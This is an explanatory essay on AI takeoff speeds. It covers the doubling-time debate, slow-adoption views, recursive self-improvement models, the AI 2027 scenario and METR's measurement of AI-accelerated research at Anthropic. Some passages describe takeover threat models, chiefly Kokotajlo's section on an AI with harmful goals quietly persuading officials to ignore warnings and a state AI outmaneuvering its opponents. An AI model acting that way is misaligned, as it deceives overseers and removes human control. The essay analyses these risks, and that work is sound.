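Yudkowsky is right that one can always find a precursor, so "something slightly worse came first" is a weak prediction. The doubling criterion avoids this problem because it requires the precursors to double world output, which an almost critical nuclear pile would not do. The two sides then disagree about whether almost-finished AI is more like that pile or more like an early car, which people bought even though it was bad. Customers already pay for AI with obvious gaps, which supports the comparison with the car. But a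 product can sell well without raising world growth to anywhere near 19 percent a year.

Yudkowsky's point about regulation is a separate objection to Christiano's forecast. The forecast is about economic output, so regulation could make it wrong even if AI improved gradually. But to do that, regulators would have to hold back much of the economy, including work such as programming and accounting that firms can hand to software without needing much permission from them.

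### Power before growth

Daniel Kokotajlo, the corresponding author of AI Impacts' search for precedents, came to think that output is the wrong thing to measure. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, he argues that what matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. This could come years before or after growth picks up.

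One reason is that growth takes time, because companies have to design and test new products, build factories and displace established competitors. Conquest can be quicker. Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Another reason is that an AI has to be cheaper than workers before it can replace many of them. An AI that costs a million dollars a day would be useless for ordinary jobs but might be worth the money to a political faction.

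Instead of seizing power openly, an AI with harmful goals might only need to persuade those in charge to keep ignoring the people who warn about it, which is probably much easier than speeding up the world economy. Or rival governments might keep their best AI to themselves, so nobody could buy it.

Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers dominated the oceans and directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and in his view it was already too late for others to do much about their dominance. But world growth did not pick up much until around 1850. He uses the example to respond to Christiano, who had compared a slow takeoff to the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. Kokotajlo warns against relying too much on the analogy. One weakness is that the conquests were spread over two centuries, while AI would have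 to achieve something similar in a few years.

He also describes two futures in which the doubling criterion gives the wrong answer. In the first, firms take several years to put new AI to use. Weaker systems are very profitable, researchers can see progress accelerating and everybody is worried, but by the time robots and self-driving cars have spread widely enough to affect output, far more powerful AI exists, and growth goes from 3 percent to 300 percent. This counts as a fast takeoff under the criterion, though few people would have been surprised. In the second, a government takes over the country's main computing centers and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI soon outmaneuvers its opponents, but it is so expensive that the economy changes slowly. Because output doubles over four years before it doubles in one, the takeoff counts as slow even though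 people lost control almost at once.

Christiano uses economic growth as his measure because he considers it a good indicator of AI's other large effects, including military advantage. Kokotajlo replies that if the important skills arrive together, AI takes off too abruptly for output to give any warning, and if they arrive separately, the skills that bring power may come well before the ones that bring growth. This leaves out Christiano's own position, which is that the skills improve together but slowly enough for firms to use them along the way. Kokotajlo has shown that power could come before growth, and he doesn't claim more than that.

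Instead of output, Kokotajlo proposes five signs of a slow takeoff: small failures give people a chance to learn before a catastrophe, the leading AIs differ from one another, many people take the risk seriously, progress is spread over many projects, and the world has already become strange. These are closer to what people care about than output is, but Kokotajlo admits that they lack precise criteria, so two people could disagree about whether a given year met them. In the comments on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, a reader asked about the share prices of companies such as Google, which could rise as soon as investors expect profits from AI. Share prices are easy to measure, but they also move for many other reasons.

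### A continuum that runs past human level

In *From AGI to ASI*, Google DeepMind researchers Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) extend the idea of gradual generality beyond AGI. They treat intelligence as a continuum on which human level is one point. They base this on the Legg-Hutter score, a theoretical measure that averages how well a system does at every task a computer could in principle pose, with more weight on simpler tasks. They define AGI as a system that matches a median person at most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as one that outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology. The far end of the continuum is a mathematical ideal that no real computer can run.

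Today's models are already superhuman in many respects, so the first AGI will be too. Genewein and colleagues therefore suspect that society may go through a series of changes as AI produces breakthroughs in one field after another, rather than the single great change usually expected when AGI arrives.

Their economic argument does not require AI to get any smarter. Each year, hardware provides about 1.5 times as much computing power per dollar, and better algorithms cut the computing needed to run a given model to about a third. Together, these reduce the cost of a given piece of AI work by at least three-quarters a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Genewein and colleagues call the result cognitive industrialization, by analogy with the mechanization of manual work. It would cover whatever today's best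 models can do at great expense, such as translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks.

Falling prices also weaken Kokotajlo's point about cost, but only after a delay. At that rate, his million-dollar-a-day AI would take five years to fall to about $1,000 a day, and a lot could happen in politics in that time.

Genewein and colleagues also estimate that effective computing power, which combines better hardware, better algorithms and higher spending, grows about tenfold a year. If AI output grew at the same rate and AI were a perfect substitute for people, the doubling criterion would fail, as in the last row of the table. But the value of AI output should grow more slowly than effective computing power, because prices fall as AI becomes abundant and because the most valuable uses come first.

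The continuum that Genewein and colleagues describe does not rule out a threshold. The Legg-Hutter score rises smoothly with computing power only if the algorithms are ideal, and they say that real systems may progress unevenly. A measure that averages over every possible task can also rise smoothly while performance on the few tasks that matter most to the economy changes abruptly. Genewein and colleagues leave open how fast progress will be, with possibilities ranging from AI as an ordinary technology to self-reinforcing growth.

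### Christiano's forecasts since 2021

In 2021 Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff, by his own criterion, at about 30 percent. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gave his figure as about a third and noted that this made him the gradualist only by comparison. Christiano put the chance of the more extreme kind of future that Yudkowsky expects at 10 to 20 percent. Kokotajlo put the chance of a fast takeoff at 70 percent.

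Christiano later raised his estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff to between 40 and 50 percent. By then almost all of that probability was on cases close to the dividing line, where AI output grows a little too fast for the four-year doubling to finish in time. His estimate for really abrupt scenarios fell below 10 percent, so he had become more confident that AI itself would not jump, although he was less confident of his forecast of output.

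By November 2026, Paul Christiano was much more worried about speed. In the Hinton Lectures, a series of public talks on AI safety in Toronto, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and a meaningful risk within six to twelve months (transcript in Christiano and Wiblin 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. In the same interview, he said that his clearest mistake as a forecaster was to expect slower progress, and that there is "very little chance" of a transition that looks smooth (quoted in thezvi 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*).

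Part of the evidence was a Center for AI Safety test made up of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reported that AI did under 2 percent of them acceptably a year earlier and about 40 percent by the time of the lectures. Over two months, Christiano had raised his estimate of the chance of sustained acceleration from 50 percent to about two thirds, though he said the data behind it were weak. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he sees no evidence that progress will slow within four years. He worries that machine learning could soon have a month like mathematics had in October, when by his account AI achieved more than the field had in the previous decade.

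The freelance results fit the gradual view in one respect, because AI went through a stage where it could do some of the jobs but not others. But a rise from 2 to 40 percent in a year gives firms very little time to reorganize around each level of ability before AI reaches the next.

Christiano's one-in-three scenario is also hard to reconcile with his 2018 forecast. Suppose superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027 and world output doubles over the following year. For the forecast to hold, output at the end of 2027 would have to be at least twice its level at the end of 2023. At ordinary growth of about 3 percent a year, output will have risen by only about 9 percent by the end of 2026, so it would have to grow by more than 80 percent in 2027 alone. The forecast could still come true if the time needed to build factories and robots held growth back for several years after superintelligence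 arrived, but in that case weaker systems would not have transformed the economy first.

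## The view that there is no threshold, only many skills and slow adoption

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about the years before AGI, but both expect the world to change very quickly once it exists. Other writers doubt that AGI will be a turning point. Robin Hanson thinks competence consists mostly of many particular skills, which developers will have to build area by area. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, thinks AI can become general as a growing collection of services, without any single agent being general. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think no level of ability has special significance, because the economic effects depend on how fast people and organizations adapt.

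### Many particular skills

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson argued that intelligence depends mainly on having many tools, none of them fully general. Most of the value of ordinary tools comes from specialized ones, and he saw no reason why mental tools should differ. In the 1960s, some researchers thought that a machine that could play chess could do almost anything, because chess seemed to require real intelligence. Hanson thought they underestimated how many kinds of problem the world contains.

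Hanson bets that everyone inherits the same big library of ways to do particular things, and that clever people apply it faster and more reliably because they have better brain hardware. That would explain why people who are good at mathematics tend to learn other difficult things quickly, a pattern that otherwise suggests a few general abilities underlie most skills. If he is right, an AI that becomes brilliant at mathematics has not acquired the rest of the library. He compares AI developers to a country that trains its people mainly in mathematics and tries to live by selling mathematical advice. The country would stay poor, because the world buys little of that advice and mathematical skill helps little in other professions.

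In November 2026, Hanson applied this argument to recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. He predicted that even explosive gains in mathematics and coding would take decades to spread through the world economy, because the resulting systems could not learn most other jobs much faster than before. Many people attribute the rapid progress in these two fields to computers' ability to check the answers, which is much harder to do for a manager's decisions.

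The comparison suits mathematics better than coding, because almost every industry depends on software and a good programmer can build tools for fields they have no skill in. AI research also consists largely of mathematics and code.

Hanson's record on AI is mixed. In 2019 he thought human-level AI was at least a century away, which now looks far too long. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of the predictions in their 2008 debate, also reports that he viewed Cyc, an attempt to build an AI from a large database of logically connected facts, more favorably than Yudkowsky did. Language models have succeeded by applying one learning method to an enormous amount of text. This favors general methods, although Hanson could reply that the text contains the library he has in mind.

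He does not expect slow change forever. In 2018 he wrote that he expected rapid change once AI could replace nearly all human workers.

### General capability as a set of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questions the assumption that a very capable AI must resemble a mind with its own goals. Customers want particular tasks done, such as translating a contract or designing an engine, and Drexler calls each of these a service. He expects the range of services to grow until it covers nearly everything people want done. In a talk at the EA Global conference (2018), he explained that "comprehensive" in his phrase "comprehensive AI services" conveys the same breadth as "general" in AGI, without implying a single agent.

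The collection can be general because one of its services is developing new services. Suppose a client wants a task done that no existing system can do. One system interprets the request and asks questions, another proposes a design, and others build it, test it and monitor its performance in use. Together they can acquire any skill, although none could alone. The finished product does not need the ability to learn. A translation system, for example, may need deep knowledge of history and chemistry but not of how to train other AIs.

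In Drexler's model, AI progress could become very fast without any system rewriting itself. He reasons that AI will gradually automate all human tasks, including those that make up AI research. He expects advanced services to exist before any AGI agent does, so such an agent would enter a world where those services could already do most of what it can.

Some recent systems look like this. In May 2026, Google claimed that a few dozen AI agents with specialized roles had built an operating system for about $900. Reviewers in Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, could not assess the claim properly because Google had released neither the code nor the instructions, which were thousands of lines long. Even so, the division of labor resembles Drexler's.

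The specialization came from software wrapped around a model, whereas Drexler in 2019 imagined systems developed for particular tasks. AI companies also sell general agents, which he thought would offer little extra value. He can accommodate both facts because he defines a service by what it does, not how it works. But that definition is so broad that almost any successful AI product would fit it.

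### Why AGI would not be a milestone

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *At a glance*, a guide to their essays, that no threshold of capability will lead to sudden impacts. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. Once the bomb exploded, the Manhattan Project's scientists could not doubt that they had succeeded, and it changed world politics almost at once. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AGI to bring neither such clear proof of success nor such rapid change.

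To show why AGI would be hard to recognize, they imagine a much better version of OpenAI's o3, a model that could search the web and run programs. This version always finds the right page and can use any software it downloads. If asked to play chess, for example, it downloads a chess engine and beats everyone. By some definitions it would be an AGI. But it could not learn new skills on the job without further training, so it would still fail at a lot of real work, and meeting the definition would have little immediate effect.

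Narayanan and Kapoor make their main economic argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). The essay separates the invention of new AI methods, the development of products and the adoption of those products, each of which has its own speed limits. Even if a model can review contracts as well as a lawyer, somebody still has to turn it into a product that works with a law firm's files. The lawyers have to learn when to trust it, the firm has to decide who checks its work and what to charge, and someone has to settle who pays for its mistakes. Meanwhile, people move to tasks that AI cannot yet do, so the set of "economically valuable work" keeps changing. Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to put AI in the same class as electricity, and they expect it to transform the economy over decades.

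Noah Smith, an economics writer, gives this view some support in *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* (July 2026). He thinks AGI has certainly arrived, yet finds that most people live much as they did before. By his definition, AGI came without a shock. But people with a stricter definition can answer that the important event has not happened yet.

The argument applies much better to productive uses of AI than to harmful ones. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that attackers do not have to wait for slow organizations to adopt a technology. For misuse, they rely on a separate argument about strengthening society's defenses.

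### How factories adopted electricity

The best-known precedent for slow adoption is the electric factory. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, David (1990) used it to help explain why productivity was not improving rapidly at the time, even though computers were.

Light bulbs were on sale by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. But as History News Network recounts, an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient. Electric motors then supplied less than 5 percent of the power driving factory machinery, according to *The Productivity Paradox*, an online summary of David's work. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, put electricity's share at just over 50 percent in 1919 and nearly 80 percent in 1929. American manufacturing output, relative to the labor and capital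 used, grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades before 1919 and by more than 5 percent a year over the next ten years.

Much of the delay came from the design of factory buildings. In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned long shafts, and belts carried the power to the machines. The machines had to stand near the shafts, often on several floors, and repairs in one department could stop the whole plant. At first, owners mostly kept this arrangement and used each electric motor to turn a shaft for a group of machines. The large gains came when every machine had its own motor. Owners could then place the machines in the order of the work, on a single floor, in a lighter building without heavy shafts overhead. But that usually meant building a new factory while the old one still worked.

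A hypothetical example shows why a factory owner would wait to switch to electricity. Suppose an old steam plant, already paid for, can make a product for $80. A new electric plant can make it for $60, plus $30 to cover construction. Someone with no factory would build the electric one, since a new steam plant would have construction costs too. The owner of the old plant would keep it, because $80 is less than the $90 total for the electric one.

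David and Wright warn against a purely technological explanation of the delay. Electricity became much cheaper after about 1914, as large regional power companies replaced small generators. War and new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than they had been a decade earlier. Investment conditions were also good. The length of the delay therefore depended partly on circumstances in the United States and is not a general rule for how technologies spread.

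The precedent also shows that slow adoption can end abruptly. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of manufacturing industries in the 1920s. Even so, productivity across the private economy rose by only about 22 percent in the decade, or 2 percent a year, whereas Christiano's criterion requires output to grow by about 19 percent a year. If AI followed the same timetable, starting with the launch of ChatGPT in 2022, its productivity surge would begin around 2060.

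### Reasons to expect AI to spread faster

People can start using a language model without replacing a building, but Narayanan argues in *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide presentation based on the essay, that they can pick up software quickly and still use it very little. About 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. In another of his examples, which the publisher O'Reilly reported, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's free users and 7 percent of its paying users were using its stronger reasoning models on a given day for a time in 2025. But these figures do not show that the gap between access and use will last for decades, and a developer can close part of it in a day by making the stronger model the default.

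Unlike an electric motor, AI can also do some of the work of adapting a firm to use it, such as writing the software that connects it to the firm's records, drafting new procedures and teaching the staff. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes the belief, common among people who work on AI safety, that superintelligence, unlike earlier technologies, would transform the world very soon after arriving.

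Narayanan's reply draws on software engineering, where adoption has been fastest. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), he divides the job roughly into thirds: deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that somebody has checked and will maintain. If AI wrote the code instantly and nothing else changed, engineers would finish projects only 1.5 times as fast. He finds that engineers have instead spent the time saved on deciding and delivering.

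The interviewer, Yascha Mounk, asked why AI would not learn to do those parts too within three, five or ten years. Testing and maintenance seem possible to automate. Accountability is harder to automate, because a firm may want a person to blame when something fails. But firms can change even that, and Narayanan's own side thinks many limits are adjustable. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that clinical trials will hold back AI-designed drugs, then ask whether computer simulation and better regulation could shorten the trials.

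Mounk also suggested that new companies might organize themselves around AI from the start. They would not have to persuade anybody to give up old habits. In the factory example, a newcomer with total costs of $90 could not undercut an old plant that produced for $80. But if AI let a newcomer do the same work for $20, the old plant would have to change quickly or lose its customers. This threat is most serious in fields such as software, where a new firm needs little equipment and no license, and much less serious for hospitals and power companies.

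Hanson also argues that if AI had greatly improved programmers' productivity, their total pay should have risen noticeably, and that it has not. One reader replied that engineers had recognized the value of AI agents for only about a year, and the quicker executives for perhaps half that, so none had yet been through an annual review or planned the next year's hiring with agents in mind. That is a good reply in 2026, but it will soon lose force as companies complete those reviews and plans. Hanson's prediction is also weak because total pay depends on how much more software customers want when it gets cheaper. If they want only a little more, programmers could become far more productive while their total pay fell.

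Arguments like these have changed few minds. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two groups may differ less in their beliefs about AI than in their starting assumptions.

### Predictions and possible refutations

If Hanson is right, automation should advance one field at a time, and each field should need its own data, tools and development work. He has suggested measuring AI progress by tracking the automation of American jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor's account implies that AI will take over many tasks before it takes over whole jobs, and that more people will decide what AI should do and check the results. Productivity might dip at first, since firms pay for data systems and retraining before they benefit. Larger gains would follow years later, once firms had reorganized. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve, and James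 Pethokoukis's *AI anxiety* (2026) lists it among the reasons to doubt that better AI will quickly speed up growth.

Slow growth today cannot confirm Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because Yudkowsky also expects ordinary growth until superintelligence arrives. Growth will be more informative after AI can do nearly all the work people do at a computer. If it were still around 3 percent five years later, Narayanan and Kapoor would have strong support. If hospitals, banks and governments had reorganized within a year or two and output was growing several times faster than before, their view would be wrong.

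Hanson would be wrong if a system trained mainly on mathematics and code could learn to run a warehouse or negotiate a sale with little further development. He has said that his view of intelligence could change if he saw examples of single innovations that greatly improved a whole system, or evidence of important differences in design between human brains and those of other primates. Drexler's model would be wrong if one self-improving agent outpaced everyone else's combined AI research.

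In 2025, O'Reilly reported that Narayanan expected even recursive self-improvement to follow the usual slow pattern. Narayanan has since added one large exception. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote, Narayanan (2026) says that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He still denies that any laboratory achievement could suddenly put everyone out of work. Kapoor and colleagues have begun testing whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research. In the first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers the agents wrote. The researchers plan to repeat the tests as models improve.

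## The view that progress is gradual until AI automates AI research

The fourth view centers on Narayanan's exception. People who hold it expect AI to improve fairly steadily while humans do most of the research. Once AI does most of it, each new model helps to build the next one sooner, and progress that used to take years might take months. For this to happen, AI only has to become good enough at AI research, without any new kind of intelligence appearing first.

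Few people do AI research, so automating it could transform the AI companies while most of the economy changes little. The companies would earn a lot from coding tools and other products, but hospitals, shops and factories would work much as before until AI was far better than people at nearly everything.

### The condition for acceleration

Recursive self-improvement works in rounds. A laboratory has its models write code, run experiments and analyze the results, so it more quickly finds better ways to build AI. It then uses those methods to train a better model, which speeds up the next round. But researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so each improvement takes more work than the last. Progress accelerates only if research speeds up faster than the difficulty rises.

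In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined whether better software could drive this process without any new chips, which they called a software intelligence explosion. The answer depends on a number $r$, which is how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research done on it doubles. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that software twice as efficient does twice as much research per month. Each doubling of efficiency then takes

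$$2^{1/r - 1}$$

times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates if $r$ is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

If $r = 2$ and the first doubling takes a year, the next four take about 8.5, 6, 4.2 and 3 months, so efficiency rises 32-fold in less than three years. If $r = 0.5$, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and the same gain takes 31 years. If the $r = 2$ pattern continued indefinitely, efficiency would become infinite after about 41 months. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to slow any such growth into an S-shaped curve long before that, but nobody knows at what point the slowdown would come for AI research.

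Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, gives a more detailed condition, modeled on the reproduction number of a disease:

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}.$$

Here $a$ is how strongly better AI raises the productivity of research, $\chi$ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, training and deployment, and $\sigma$ is how quickly further progress gets harder. The effects of a small improvement grow from one generation of models to the next if $\mathcal{R}$ is above 1, and shrink if it is below 1.

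Burtsev's examples measure capability from 0 (today) to 1 (the limit of current methods), with $\chi = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 2$ today. If $a = 6$ and capability rises by 0.01, the feedback makes research 3 percent more productive while rising difficulty makes it 2 percent less productive, so $\mathcal{R}$ is 1.5 and the improvement amplifies itself. If $a = 0.5$, the feedback adds only 0.25 percent against the same 2 percent loss, so $\mathcal{R}$ is 0.125 and the boost fades.

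| Strength of feedback ($a$) | Years until AGI | Further years until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

These dates are illustrations rather than forecasts, because Burtsev chose the starting rate so that AGI would arrive in 2050 without feedback, and nobody has measured $a$, $\chi$ or $\sigma$. The more useful result is that, with $a = 6$, feedback shortens the wait for AGI by about two thirds but shortens the time from AGI to superintelligence by 96 percent. People who roughly agree about when AGI will arrive could therefore still disagree completely about the following decade.

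The acceleration also ends, because $\sigma$ rises as capability approaches the limit of current methods. With $a = 6$, the reproduction number falls below 1 between AGI and superintelligence. A new method could raise the limit and start another acceleration.

A laboratory that hires more people or buys more chips makes faster progress, but in the basic model this does not change its reproduction number, $\mathcal{R}$. Rapid improvement on benchmarks is therefore poor evidence that AI research has become self-amplifying. It is just as easy to miss that research has become self-amplifying, because a laboratory whose $\mathcal{R}$ has barely passed 1 looks much like one whose $\mathcal{R}$ is still just below it. Two laboratories can also sustain the process together when neither could alone. If each has a reproduction number of 0.7 by itself and gets another 0.4 from the other's discoveries,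 their combined number is 1.1.

### Coding first, the wider economy last

The best-known forecast of this kind is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. In the scenario, AI agents in mid-2025 are expensive and unreliable, though many firms find uses for them.

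In the scenario *AI 2027*, a company called OpenBrain uses a better agent for its own research in early 2026, and its algorithms improve 50 percent faster. Late that year it releases a version that costs a tenth as much. The market for junior programmers is in turmoil and the stock market rises by 30 percent, according to Knowt's study notes on the scenario. During 2027 OpenBrain automates most of its research, which then moves ten times as fast, and builds a superhuman AI researcher. By the end of the year it has a superintelligence that does not share human goals.

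In this story, programmers and investors notice the change early, but most other people have little time to notice it. OpenBrain's best models do their most important work inside the company, so that work isn't delayed while customers reorganize. If world output then doubled within a year, the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's criterion.

### How much AI speeds up AI research today

Anthropic has published figures showing that its Claude models write most of the code it merges. Tom's Hardware reported in June 2026 that the share was more than 80 percent, and an October securities filing put it above 90 percent for September. This share is a weak measure of research speed, because a person may still decide what nearly all of that code should do. Anthropic's engineers were also merging eight times as much code as in 2021–2025, but the company's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly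 overstates the gain in productivity.

Anthropic's estimate of who leads the work is more relevant. Anthropic used ratings by its own models to estimate that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Outsiders can't check the ratings, but generous ratings alone could explain the rise only if the rating standards had changed a lot between those months.

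METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has done the most detailed outside study. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, including the scores of three unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

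The main evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

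The index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI may be improving unusually fast, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists both points among METR's own caveats.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. It is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) was not the cause. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details could help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating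 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports another complaint, that METR cannot be a real check on Anthropic while it depends on the company for access. METR has nonetheless disagreed with Anthropic in public. In August, Anthropic said its models had not reached its early-warning threshold, the point at which AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that models from July had already reached it.

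Employees give much higher estimates than METR does. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. It is unclear what they mean by this. After an earlier claim of a fourfold gain, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggested a strict test of whether the company would do equally well without AI if its technical staff did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The post judged this very unlikely.

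METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic's surveys in May for their small samples and question framing. A controlled trial gives a stronger reason to distrust such answers. In 2025 METR had 16 experienced programmers list real tasks from software projects they knew well, then randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. As IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* recounts, the programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, although they had expected to be 24 percent faster and still believed afterward that it had made them 20 percent faster.

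Most of the developers used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, now very old models, so the slowdown probably no longer holds. The trial was also small and covered only people who knew their code unusually well. But better models do not make people better at judging their own speed, and the developers' estimates were off by nearly 40 percentage points, which is a good reason to discount polls that rely on such judgments.

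OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents finish the company's research tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October, and for tasks that would take four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35 percent of those that involved launching one. OpenAI concludes that people are still central to its research.

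### How the forecasts have moved

*AI 2027* never treated the year in its title as certain. Its authors' median forecasts at publication were somewhat later, as Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. In December 2025 they released a new model that gave May 2031 for an AI able to take over coding and July 2034 for superintelligence, according to the Japanese technology writer 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*.

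The forecast dates then moved earlier, back toward the original ones. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026), from the organization behind the scenario, moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only small changes in August.

The authors also compared their scenario with events. According to the newsletter Second Thoughts, they estimated that overall progress was at 65 percent of the predicted pace, but that figure came mostly from benchmarks and data centers. They put the speed-up of AI research at only 17 percent of what they had predicted. The revenue of leading laboratories was at 80 percent of the prediction at the time, and later passed it. Revenue had therefore come much closer to the scenario than the research speed-up that was supposed to drive it, which fits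 Christiano's view better than theirs.

METR's report reversed this. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI has sped up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate, which puts the real world five months ahead of the scenario. Even with Kokotajlo's aggressive assumptions, their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a speed-up by November 2026. METR's benchmark estimate is 1.9, and counting only 80 percent of the gain above 1 gives about 1.7. The same calculation turns METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 into 1.2 to 2.6.

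The main milestone in the update is a superhuman AI researcher, at which point a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. All the authors now think this will probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Eli Lifland's median had been about 2030. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

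They reached these dates by several methods. Extending the recent trend with no further acceleration gives July to September 2027. Keeping only the runs of their model that match METR's estimate gives a median of February 2027. Extrapolating from employees' reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. Davidson's simple model gives superintelligence in about a year if software alone can sustain the feedback.

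The methods are less independent than they look, because most rely on the past year at Anthropic and the authors call METR's report their biggest single source of evidence. The authors also have not worked out why their earlier model was so wrong, so it is hard to know how much to trust the same model refitted to the new figure. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the update but still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent.

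### Computing power and experiments

AI research needs experiments, which run on chips. If a laboratory suddenly had a million automated researchers, it would not have a million times as many chips, and most of the researchers would be waiting for computing time.

A project might take six days of a researcher's work and four days of waiting for experiments to finish. If AI makes the researcher 12 times as fast, the six days shrink to half a day, but the project still takes four and a half days, so it finishes only 2.2 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast researcher could make it only 2.5 times as fast if the experiments took as long as before. This may partly explain why Anthropic's employees report a twelvefold gain while METR finds a twofold one.

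The scenario's defenders answer that smarter researchers get more out of the same chips. Scene Wiki's *AI 2027* gives their reasoning: about half the progress since 2020 has come from better algorithms, so if algorithms improved ten times as fast while computing power stayed constant, overall progress would still be five times as fast. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that algorithms could improve that fast without more computing power. The objection disputes this because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also use computing power. The defenders partly accept this but reply that a clever researcher can waste less of it, for instance by testing ideas at a smaller scale or stopping a failed run early.

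METR's findings partly support the scenario's defenders. Progress at Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute, so the extra research effort still helped despite any bottlenecks. But computing power was still growing throughout, and progress has accelerated only about twofold so far, while the scenario requires a tenfold acceleration. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about this several times during the study and has little confidence in the conclusion.

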